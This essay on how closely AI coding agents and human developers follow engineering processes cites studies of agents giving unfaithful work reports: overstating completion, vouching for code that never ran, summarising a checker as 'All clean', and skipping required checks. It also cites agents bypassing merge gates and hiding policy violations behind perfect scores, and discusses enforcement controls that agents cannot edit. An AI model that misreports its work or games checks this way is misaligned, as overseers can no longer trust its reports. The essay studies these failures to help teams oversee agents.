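Failures are correlated when a shared cause makes many workers fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave everyone worse off overall when all of them use it, because they all make the same mistakes. Many projects likewise share a coding model. If that model habitually skips a security scan, it may skip it in every project that relies on a written rule.

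Suppose a company has 20 teams, each of which must run a security scan before a release, and the average chance of skipping it is 5%. If people do the work, each team forgets independently. If every team uses the same agent, there is a 5% chance that the current model always skips the scan, and otherwise it never does.

| | Independent lapses | One shared habit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of skipped scans | 1 | 1 |
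| Chance that at least one team skips | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that five or more teams skip | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 teams skip | Practically zero | 5% |

Which version is riskier depends on the harm. If a single missed scan could expose the whole company, independent lapses are much worse, because at least one is likely. If the company can repair a few insecure releases but not 20 at once, the shared habit is worse. If each missed scan does the same amount of harm and the harm adds up, the expected harm is equal.

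Real cases fall between these extremes. People share deadlines, managers and local customs, so their lapses are only partly independent. In the KlaRa team in Hannover, for instance, no pair ever switched partners during the day. For *n* teams that each skip with probability *p*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two teams, the standard deviation of the number of skipped scans is:

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

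In the example, this is 1.0 for fully independent teams and 4.4 for one shared habit. A correlation of 0.1 among people would raise it from 1.0 to 1.7. The correlation of 0.36 from AgentLens, used here only as an illustration, would give 2.7.

The same problem arises when one agent reviews another's work. If the author and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same faults.

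Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, although some answers may have been in the training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but the results for sharing a model were mixed. Neither study covers coding. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline and on which models and questions are included.

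Whether different models break the same process rules seems to depend on the rule. In RepoComplianceBench, GPT-5.5 nearly always ran the required checks and GPT-5.3-Codex almost never did, so a company that used both would not have the same violation everywhere. But none of the four models ever withdrew unaided from a project that banned AI contributions, so mixing them would have made no difference there. Agents also differ systematically in how they write pull request descriptions, according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*.

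### What workers say afterwards

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. A claim is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or doesn't support it, so an agent can make one through overconfidence, without intending to deceive.

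The researchers separately classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 6% misreported the result of a check, and 4% misreported what the agent had done. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line and reported "All clean", although that line didn't rule out errors. Agents in this sample mostly overstated the results of real work and seldom invented work they hadn't done. However, users notice a broken feature more easily than a test that never ran, so the sample probably underrepresents invented work.

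In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a stricter criterion. They asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents, then checked the final reports against the coding agents' own records. A report did not count as false just because the work failed an unseen test. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones.

All nine false reports were among the 40 that claimed completion, so 22.5% of those claims were false. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was contradicted, though with so few reports the true rate of contradiction could be as high as 13%. In four of the six false reports on new agents, the code vouched for had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a script that differed from every version it had run.

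The agents produced in the extension tasks also made false claims. Of the 33 that the coding agent delivered, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or state contradicted.

People, like agents, misreport their work and tend to make it sound better than it was. For example, users registered far more projects as using TDD than showed any sign of it. Research on IT projects, reported in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2014), found that misreporting depends on individual traits, work climate and cultural norms as well as the poor ethics that executives tend to blame. It also found that audit teams can make misreporting more common. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for responses that sound complete, because honesty is harder to measure. The causes are probably different for people and agents, and how often people's work reports contain false claims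 is unknown.

Pull requests do allow a direct comparison, but only of how closely descriptions match the work. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) scored this match in 33,596 agent and 6,618 human pull requests. Agents' commit messages matched slightly better than people's (0.72 against 0.68), and their pull request summaries slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. But these scores measure similarity of meaning, so a false statement that all tests passed would barely change them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) notes that researchers have studied mismatches between messages and code in human commits, but very rarely in agents' pull requests.

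### Response to correction

A reminder improved test-first work in one Hannover team, and a corrective message got most agents to run checks they had skipped. So both people and agents can respond to being told they missed a step, though the team's reminder came from a teacher during a course and the agents' message came immediately after the mistake.

Agents seldom seem to correct themselves in real sessions, though Tang and colleagues' data undercount the times they do. Among the 1,504 episodes with a known resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91%, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. An episode entered the study only if a developer objected, so cases where the agent noticed its mistake first are missing. The 91% isn't a success rate for corrections either, because the outcome was unknown in nine out of ten of all episodes.

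In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, correcting a false report took a median of three more messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. Some of that effort went into finishing work the agent had already reported as done.

Some agents also leave a fault in place after being told about it. Wang and colleagues found that in eight of ten runs where DeepSeek-V4-Pro extended an existing agent, the final version still violated a requirement that had been flagged in the feedback. Repairing a design is much harder than running a skipped test, and nine of the ten runs had used all five permitted submissions, so the model may have tried to fix the fault and failed.

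Problems also recur across sessions. The next session in the same repository had an episode 52% of the time after a session with at least one, compared with 34% after a session with none. This may mean that corrections don't carry over, but some repositories are also harder to work in and some developers complain more. The Hannover team's improvement lasted for the remaining two days of its project, which is too short to show a lasting change.

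A correction carries over to an agent's next session only if somebody records it in the agent's context file. A vendor can also train a bad habit out of the model, which corrects it in every project that updates to the new version, whereas a manager has to persuade developers one at a time.

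## How high an adherence target should be

A team that mandates a process also has to decide how much conformance is enough. It can ask agents to match the human baseline, demand near-perfect conformance because software can force them to comply, or set the target by how serious the consequences of a violation are.

### Three ways to choose a target

The argument for matching the human baseline is that the team already accepts that level of adherence. If a product has held up while developers ran the tests before 90% of their changes, an agent that does the same should do about as well, and the team won't reject a useful agent for lapses it forgives in colleagues. But the baseline is usually unknown. For TDD it ranges from almost zero among developers left to themselves to 80–90% in one month-long study, and for most rules nobody has measured it. An agent and a developer with the same adherence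 rate can also pose different risks. A developer who skips the tests may know that the change only corrects a comment, while an agent may skip them before a change to the payment code, and many copies of the agent may do so at once.

Near-perfect conformance is an attractive target where software can enforce the rule, because 99.9% may take hardly more effort than 90% and nobody has to argue about exceptions. Agents don't get tired or bored, but they don't reliably follow rules they only read in a text file. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, agents' mean compliance with development-process instructions was 34.0%, though this covers only 50 instructions. A team that sets a 99% target for a rule that exists only as text has no means of reaching it. Perfect conformance can also do harm when the rule doesn't suit the case, as when an agent wrote the mandatory test incorrectly and then changed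 its patch to pass it.

Setting the target by cost concentrates effort on the rules whose violation does the most harm. Suppose following a rule costs *k* each time, and breaking it causes a loss *L* with probability *h*. Following the rule is worthwhile if *h* × *L* is greater than *k*. For example, if one in fifty skipped test runs lets a fault through and a fault costs €500 to repair, skipping a run costs €10 on average, so a test run that costs €1 is worthwhile.

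Taken literally, this calculation leads to either 100% conformance or no rule at all. A target in between makes sense when the rule doesn't suit every case, or when each further point of conformance takes more effort than the last. The approach is weak because *h* and *L* are mostly guesses, and a team in a hurry has a reason to guess low.

Before setting an adherence target, a team should ask whether following the rule improves the result. If it doesn't, *h* is zero and no target is worth enforcing.

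### Test order and the size of steps

The 2014 experiment with students found no significant relation between TDD conformance and quality, but a single conformance score mixes several habits. In their 2016 study, Fucci and colleagues separated them. They ran five-day workshops for 39 professionals at a security company and an online entertainment company. The participants worked on three programming tasks, sometimes with TDD and sometimes with a test-last method that also uses short cycles. The researchers pooled the 82 complete records and measured four properties of each:

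| Property | Measure | Median | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Typical length of a cycle | 4.4 minutes | −0.27 |
| Irregularity | Typical deviation from that length | 4.5 minutes | −0.36 |
| Test order | Share of cycles that are test-first | 33% | 0.12 |
| Refactoring | Share of cycles spent refactoring | 23% | −0.11 |

Only the first two correlations were significant. Fucci and colleagues then looked for the simplest statistical models that still explained quality and productivity well, and neither model included test order. Shortening the typical cycle from about 50 minutes, the longest in the data, to 8 minutes was associated with a quality score roughly 14 points higher on a 100-point scale.

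Refactoring remained in the quality model but was associated with lower quality, which is odd for a practice meant to improve code. The researchers suspect that developers often added untested features while refactoring, which their tool could not distinguish from pure refactoring.

The model explains only about 12% of the variation in quality, so quality probably depends mostly on other factors. The study also doesn't prove that test order is irrelevant. The correlation of 0.12 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.33, and the true interval is probably wider because each person supplied about two records. The participants also knew all the requirements in advance, and writing the test first may help most when developers don't. Its benefits may also take longer than a workshop to appear. Still, Fucci and colleagues cite two controlled experiments by Pančur and Ciglarič that kept step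 size similar in both groups and also found no effect of order. A team that wants the benefits of TDD has better evidence for requiring short, regular steps than for requiring the test first.

For agents, the closest evidence is about whether they write tests at all. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared published runs of four models on 500 bug-fixing tasks, which used a standard prompt, with new runs of the same models on the same tasks, which used a prompt that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13, and none of the differences was significant, although three models' use of computing resources changed substantially.

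Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models date from late 2025, and the benchmark measures only whether the fix works now, so it doesn't count the value of tests that stay in the project and catch later mistakes. The agents could also run the project's existing tests under either prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that running tests is pointless.

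### Review coverage and defects

McIntosh and colleagues asked whether software components with more review have fewer defects after release. They counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after each of four releases, and adjusted for other likely causes such as a component's size, earlier defects and number of occasional authors. Components with higher review coverage had significantly fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK.

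Their models predict at least one defect in a typical component once coverage falls below 60% in Qt 5.0.0 or 29% in VTK. These percentages aren't ready-made targets, because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole defect, so a prediction of 0.1 counts as one. The thresholds mark where the prediction rises above zero, which need not coincide with any particular change in the software.

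The published counts also allow a simpler comparison:

| Release | Components with defects, full coverage | Components with defects, less than full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Full coverage is associated with fewer defects in both Qt releases and with more in VTK and ITK. When McIntosh and colleagues compared the number of defects in components with and without full coverage, only Qt 5.1.0 had significantly fewer under full coverage, yet coverage had no significant effect in their models of that release. The comparison in the table is crude, since a component that changes often has more chances of both a defect and an unreviewed change. But these results are a poor basis for a precise target, because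 which releases show a significant effect depends on the method.

Among components with full coverage, review quality seemed to matter. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five additional defects where authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) extended the work and also linked reviewers' expertise to software quality.

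A replication casts doubt on these links. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome browser. The importance of the review measures depended on which other variables were in the model, and models without the review measures fitted about as well. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. An analysis of how the measures depend on one another found no direct link between review and defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more.

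Krutauz and colleagues studied how people reviewed rather than what share of changes they reviewed, so their work doesn't settle the question of coverage. A team may also want review for other reasons, such as spreading knowledge of the code. But these studies don't show that 80% coverage is safe and 60% isn't.

### Process and outcome scores in RigorBench

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) tried to measure engineering discipline in agents directly. It tested four harnesses on 100 tasks with the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for a total of about 410 runs. The process score is a weighted average of seven measures: planning, testing, recovering from errors, declining impossible tasks, keeping the program working between steps, the number of real checks in each test, and reading only the files needed. A separate score measured whether the result was correct.

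| Harness | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Superpowers | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Baseline with basic tools | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Madiraju and Madiraju, who built the winning harness, Agent-Rigor, state that its process gain is partly by construction. Agent-Rigor makes the agent write a plan first, and the benchmark rewards written plans. By the published weights, planning accounts for about 0.09 of its 0.13 lead over the baseline. The testing measure rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, and Agent-Rigor's tests contained slightly fewer checks than the baseline's. The researchers attribute this to agents outlining tests before the solution existed, which is relevant to teams that mandate early tests.

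Process and outcome scores rise together across the harnesses mainly because Agent-Rigor scores high on both. Among the other three, the harness with the lowest process score had the highest outcome score. Within a single harness, runs with better process scores did not have significantly better outcomes (the correlation was 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the baseline).

Neither comparison isolates the effect of following the process. Agent-Rigor may help agents for reasons unrelated to the habits the benchmark measures. Within a harness, harder tasks may make an agent both more careful and less successful, which would hide a real benefit. With about 100 runs for each harness, a measured correlation of 0.12 is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3.

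A larger study, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), has the first of these problems. It examined 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on 500 tasks. Agents that read more before editing solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on validation (0.50), although one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation. Each agent kept much the same habits on small and large tasks, and the choice of model affected success more than the choice of harness, so the correlations may simply reflect better models having better habits.

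Even the scoring of individual steps is uncertain. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that process evaluations often measure whether a step looks relevant rather than whether it contributed to the result.

A team should still check how the work was done as well as the result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service tasks that agents had completed with a perfect outcome score and still found violations. In one, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 without the calculator it was required to use. That did no harm, but the next sum might be wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a language model to judge similar tasks and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes concealed violations, such as telling a customer about a policy that didn't exist. They argue that some violations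 should disqualify a result, because good scores elsewhere can offset them in an average.

### From one step to a whole process

A high adherence target for each step can still allow frequent violations across the whole process. If a worker follows each step of a ten-step process 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, the worker completes the process without a violation about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

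| Conformance at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

To complete all ten steps in 95% of cases, the worker would need about 99.5% at each.

Real steps are seldom independent. If a worker follows either every step or none, 95% adherence at each step means 95% for the whole process. Adherence rates also change during a session. McMillan found that an agent's compliance with one rule tended to fall as it wrote more functions. An average over steps can also hide a step that is often skipped. A worker who always follows nine steps but follows the tenth only half the time averages 95%, yet breaks the process half the time. A team should therefore record each step separately and set a target for the whole process only if the steps depend on one another.

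### How many clean runs a target needs

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability *v* each time it applies. It gets through *n* independent cases without a violation with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ, so even a careless agent can have a clean record if *n* is small. After *n* clean cases, the highest violation rate still compatible with the record is:

1 − α^(1/*n*)

Here α is the accepted risk of being misled. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% of that risk on each side, so 30 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 1 − 0.025^(1/30), or 11.6%. If the team only worries about the rate being too high, it can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the upper limit to 9.5%.

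Working backwards with the one-sided 5% gives the number of clean cases a team needs:

| Conformance to demonstrate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same 299 for safety tests of AI models, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same 2,995 for false alarms in detecting AI-written text. In general, *n* clean cases rule out rates above approximately 3/*n*.

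A test that requires a clean record can also fail workers who meet the target. An agent whose true conformance is 99.5% exceeds a 99% target but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a violation. If the team allows one violation, it needs 473 cases for the same confidence.

The cases must resemble real work, the rule must apply in each of them, and they must be independent. If the rule applies to one task in ten, the team needs about 2,990 tasks. Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence than running new ones. Suppose a team runs 60 tasks five times each and sees no violations. If repeated runs are as strongly correlated as the successes in AgentLens (0.36), the 300 runs are worth roughly 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.36), or 123, independent ones. They rule out violation rates above about 2.4%, whereas 300 independent runs would rule out rates above about 1%.

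The same arithmetic applies to people and agents, but the test is practical only for agents. A developer who makes five changes a week needs more than a year to produce 299 cases, and behaves differently when observed. An agent can produce them in days, although the count must restart after each new model or harness release.

### Rates and volumes

A low violation rate can still mean many violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of 5,000 changes, the team has 50 violations. A developer who breaks it in 2% of 50 changes causes one. The agent would need a violation rate of 0.02% to cause only one.

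Whether the target should limit the rate of violations or their total number depends on the harm they do. If every change is worth about the same and every violation does about the same harm, the agent does less harm per change, and there is no reason to penalise it for doing more work. The total matters if a person has to repair each violation and the team can repair only ten a year. It matters even more if a single violation can do lasting damage, because an agent has a hundred times as many opportunities to commit one in 5,000 changes as in 50.

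### One team's targets

Suppose a company runs a booking service, and its agents submit 5,000 changes a year. The company and its costs are invented. The team sets a separate target for each of four rules:

| Rule | Target | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test before the code | None for the order; 90% of bug fixes include a test that fails on the old code | Order has no demonstrated effect on quality |
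| Run the tests after the last edit | 99% | Following the rule costs an agent very little |
| Get an independent review | 100% for payments, login and permissions; 95% for a random third of other changes | Harm is concentrated in a few places, and reviewers' time is limited |
| Never touch production data | No violations | One violation could do permanent damage |

**Test order.** A test-first rule is meant to show that the test can detect the bug. The team can check this afterwards by running the new test on the old code, where it should fail. This check also catches many of the empty tests that would satisfy a rule about order. The 90% target leaves room for bugs that are hard to reproduce. The team still recommends that agents write the test first, because every model in the study by Liu and colleagues solved fewer bugs without a plan that included this step, though nobody knows which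 part of the plan helped.

**Running the tests.** At 95% conformance, 250 changes a year would reach a colleague untested. If one in five of those is broken and each wastes half an hour, the team loses 25 hours a year. At 99% it loses five. A 99% target looks reachable, because the agents in RepoComplianceBench ran the required checks after one corrective message in at least 84% of the cases where they had skipped them. An agent that starts at 95% and responds as well to correction would reach about 99.2%. Raising the target to 99.9% would save another four and a half hours a year, which isn't worth a dispute over every unreliable test. The team can also check a 99% target without a special trial, since a year of records is enough to measure a 1% violation rate to within about 0.3 points.

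**Independent review.** Matching the human baseline would be a mistake here. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, on average only 48% of people's merged changes had an independent reviewer, and the team doesn't want half of its payment code to go without independent review. But at about 25 minutes for an agent's typical change, reviewing all 5,000 changes would take about 2,080 hours, more than a developer works in a year.

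If 500 changes affect payments, login or permissions, reviewing all of those and a random third of the rest takes about 830 hours. A rule to review every change, with a 40% adherence target, would take the same time, but authors would choose which changes go unreviewed. The 95% target for the random third allows for urgent fixes.

**Production data.** The team scores this rule separately. One violation suspends the agent and starts an investigation, however good its other scores are. A clean test record provides little reassurance, because 299 clean runs are compatible with a 1% violation rate, which could mean 50 incidents a year if every change gives the agent an opportunity to break the rule. The team would need about 150,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that it should expect no more than one incident in ten years.

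The team would learn more from a harder test. Kaur calculates that if a trial provokes a violation from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean result is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in which violations are rare. For this team, such a trial might be a task that the agent can finish only by opening the production database. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual rates for this rule. Even a run of clean results would not show that the agent never breaks the rule, so the team also withholds the database password.

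## Which enforcement designs suit people and agents

A team that wants the tests run before 99% of changes still has to choose how to make that happen. The designs below are ordered by how much they leave to the worker, from most to least.

| Design | What it examines | What it can stop | How it usually fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice | Nothing | Nothing | The worker never reads it, or reads it and carries on | Writing and updating the text |
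| Reminder | Whether the moment for a step has come | Nothing | The worker learns to ignore it | Interruptions |
| Feedback after the fact | Finished work | Only a repetition | Nobody acts on it, or the harm is already done | Repairs |
| Check before a commit | Commands and edits as they happen | A forbidden command or a faulty commit | The check misstates the rule | Building the checks, and false alarms |
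| Gate on merging | Test results and approvals | The merge | The approval is empty, the tests are weak, or somebody waives the gate | Waiting |
| Independent review of the evidence | Records the worker can't change | Acceptance of the work | The records leave out what matters | A reviewer's time |

*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) sorts frameworks for coding agents by what the agent can ignore. Some try to persuade the agent through instructions in the prompt. Others focus on a strong specification and trust the agent to build it. A third group, which includes Hartman's framework, Consort, uses controls that the agent cannot edit. Hartman has registered the hypothesis that Consort leads to better code but has not yet tested it.

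### Advice, reminders and later feedback

Written advice costs very little. The rules file that Dhuri gave to four agents added about three cents to a three-step task in Claude Code. Dhuri also tested three of the agents with a filter in front of a simulated web service. They attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked every one. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

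All five blocked attempts came from one agent. Because of a mistake in the experiment's script, no agent with the rules file had access to the service without the filter. The study shows that a filter works, but not how well the file would have worked alone.

Yang and colleagues found that reminders and corrections get agents to do some of the steps they skip, but have almost no effect on rules that require an agent to stop. Google has used automatic reminders for people. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), the owner of part of the codebase may commit an urgent change before review but has to name a reviewer. The system then reminds both of them until the reviewer approves the change.

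Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, used to allow code review after a commit more widely than it does now. Chromium's *Code reviews* lists the permitted cases, such as undoing a recent patch that broke the build, updating documentation, or making the same mechanical edit in many directories. Only the author's judgement limited the option to those cases, though authors were not supposed to use it merely because a change was urgent or a reviewer was slow. The reviewer still had to read the change.

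### ContextCov: executable checks from a context file

A check that runs while the agent works can stop a violation before it does any harm, but somebody has to turn the rule into a program. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automates this in four steps:

1. ContextCov reads the context file together with its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction as a sentence that makes sense by itself.
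2. The model sorts the instructions into rules about commands, rules about patterns in the code, rules about how parts of the program may depend on one another, and design principles that need judgement.
3. A coding agent writes a short Python check for each rule of the first three kinds, and developers can read, edit or disable the checks. For design principles, it writes guidance for a model that will act as judge.
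4. During the task, ContextCov compares each monitored command with the checks before letting it run, and examines the code the agent has written.

Microsoft's instructions for the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, forbid agents to compile with `npm run compile`. If an agent tries it, ContextCov stops the command, quotes the rule, and directs the agent to the output of the editor's build task instead. ContextCov only warns about violations of design principles, because the judge could easily be wrong.

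ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. It treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three competing tools everywhere in the project, even if the rule's writer meant only one folder. Sharma prefers a false alarm, which a developer can correct by rewriting the rule, to a violation that nobody notices.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. In one group of runs, the agent had only the context file. In the second, another model criticised each patch, and in the third, ContextCov gave the feedback. The agent could receive up to five rounds of either kind of feedback.

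| | Context file only | Model critic | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no violation at the end | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Violations left per run | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Mean time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

Part of the 21-point gain over the context file alone comes from using the same checks to guide the agent and to score the result. Human annotators agreed with about 83% of the violations the checks found in the projects' existing code, so about one in six was a false alarm. An agent that changes good code to satisfy a faulty check still counts as compliant.

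The critic's result is also doubtful because Sharma gives the same figures, 151 clean runs of 300 and 1.01 violations per run, for a different measure, the critic's own verdict on those patches. One of the two entries may be a copying error, so the result is weak evidence that a model critic makes compliance worse.

ContextCov's lead in bugs fixed has p-values of 0.031 and 0.046, without a correction for three comparisons. The usual correction would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and neither difference would be significant. It is safer to conclude that the checks did not prevent agents from fixing bugs.

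The violations that remained at the end of the ContextCov runs all concerned patterns in the code, and none broke command or dependency rules. This is encouraging for rules that forbid a command, but intercepting commands can't enforce a rule that requires one. If an agent never tries to run the tests, there is nothing to intercept, so the team needs another check when the agent submits its work.

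### Gates on merging and people's exceptions

Few open-source projects have a gate on merging. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) found some form of branch protection (settings that restrict changes to important branches) in only about 10% of packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python. Most of those packages were no longer maintained, so the share among active projects may be higher.

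Review is more common where software enforces it. Gerrit blocks a merge until somebody has reviewed the change, while review on GitHub is usually optional. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) calculates 0.175 reviews per changed file in projects that use Gerrit and 0.047 in projects on GitHub. Blocking merges may explain part of this nearly fourfold difference, but different kinds of projects choose the two systems, and satisfied reviewers on GitHub often leave no comment to count.

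Automated tests often show people a problem without blocking the merge. In *Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2016), 8% of pull requests failed their tests and were merged without a fix. For agents' pull requests, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. A pull request with a 70% chance of merging would still have about a 66% chance after one more failure, whereas it would have no chance if every check had to pass before a merge.

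Even an enforced test gate is only as good as its tests. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,270 open-source projects that used continuous integration. In 85% of them, at least one build stayed broken for more than four days. This is less serious than it sounds, because the projects averaged about 420 builds each and one long failure was enough to count. The test coverage figures are more worrying, although they were available for only 51 projects. Tests exercised 79% of the code on average but only 4% in one project, where a passing build is almost no evidence that a change works.

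Unreliable tests cause a different problem. In *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, Maipradit, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied OpenStack, a group of cloud-computing projects where each change must pass both code review and automatic builds. OpenStack's guidelines tell developers, in capital letters, not to rerun a failed build just to see whether it fails again. Developers still reran a failed build without changing the code in 55% of the 41,868 reviews that had a failure.

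Some of these reruns were reasonable, since 42% of the rerun versions eventually passed. The guideline also allows a rerun after the developer has looked into the failure, and the records don't show which developers had done so. But the reruns used 187 years of computing time, of which Maipradit and colleagues consider only about 17 justified. Survey answers from 24 community members, most with more than five years' service, suggest that developers often rerun builds even though they know how much computing time it uses.

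Chromium's *Code review owners* announced a service that would file a bug report whenever a change had only its author's approval. The service was a temporary step. On 24 March 2021, the project ended its code-review waivers and had Gerrit block unreviewed changes, according to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*. Google employees had used the waivers more often than outside contributors, who rarely used them.

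The remaining exceptions are narrow. A bot may approve a change that software can show to be harmless, such as a clean reversal of a recent patch, but it can't give the separate approval required from an owner of the code. Large mechanical edits can skip the owners' approval but still need review by a second person. Several people can bypass the gate in an emergency. Chromium kept review for documentation because senior staff thought the better quality was worth the delay. In January 2022, *PSA* (Clinton, 2022) announced a stricter rule after reports that problematic changes were still landing without review. Chromium's pages don't give review rates before and after 2021, so the effect of the gate is unknown.

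Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, does have figures for a gate that people could waive at first and couldn't later. They come from Bashi AI, a startup where Manji and two other engineers direct coding agents. The gate requires a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's, both for the exact version that is merged. Manji worked out from GitHub's records how many merges had both:

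| Period in 2026 | State of the gate | Merges with both |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 103 of 391 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | In force, with emergency exceptions | 41 of 59 (69%) |
| 3 to 16 October, main branch only | In force throughout | 263 of 263 (100%) |

When people skipped a step in the first period, it was almost always the approval, which needs a colleague's time, since the automated tests had passed before 97% of merges. Those merges broke no rule, because the team only began working under the rule on 28 September. In the second period, agents bypassed the gate for individual merges, mostly under an emergency procedure that the company had recorded.

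People accept some gates. The developers of Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, have detailed rules about labels, reviews and signatures for each merge. *Extending the team with a project-specific bot* (2021) describes a bot that checks these requirements, then signs and carries out the merge. New maintainers had found the signing difficult. The bot became every maintainer's usual way to merge. At first it reported only one missing requirement per attempt, but the developers changed it to list them all at once.

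### A workflow whose gates are instructions

*IACDM* (2026) argues that a gate in a human process is a social convention that the people it constrains can waive, rush or declare satisfied. For an agent, it recommends a gate that runs outside the model. Software can constrain people too, as Chromium's gate does, but *IACDM* does identify a weakness in workflows where an agent operates its own controls.

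In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the logs of a workflow they had designed and used in Claude Code for nine pieces of work, including software, books and their own paper. The user approves a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list in turn. A reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. A main agent, the orchestrator, then gives each task to an executor agent along with a list of the files it may change.

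After every block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and must stop if it finds a change that no task declared. Apart from the reviewer's lack of permission to edit files, nearly all of these controls are instructions to the model they are meant to control.

The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in four:

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks that reported it | Stops |
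|---|---|---|
| Program that synchronises files with cloud storage | 6 | 3 |
| Orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| Command used to verify a task | 1 | 0 |
| Executor | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the four stops caught an agent doing something it hadn't declared, which was running a syntax check that left temporary files behind. Within the folder, the executor otherwise made lasting changes only to the listed files. Abdo and Brom did no runs without the controls, so they can't tell whether the file lists were the reason.

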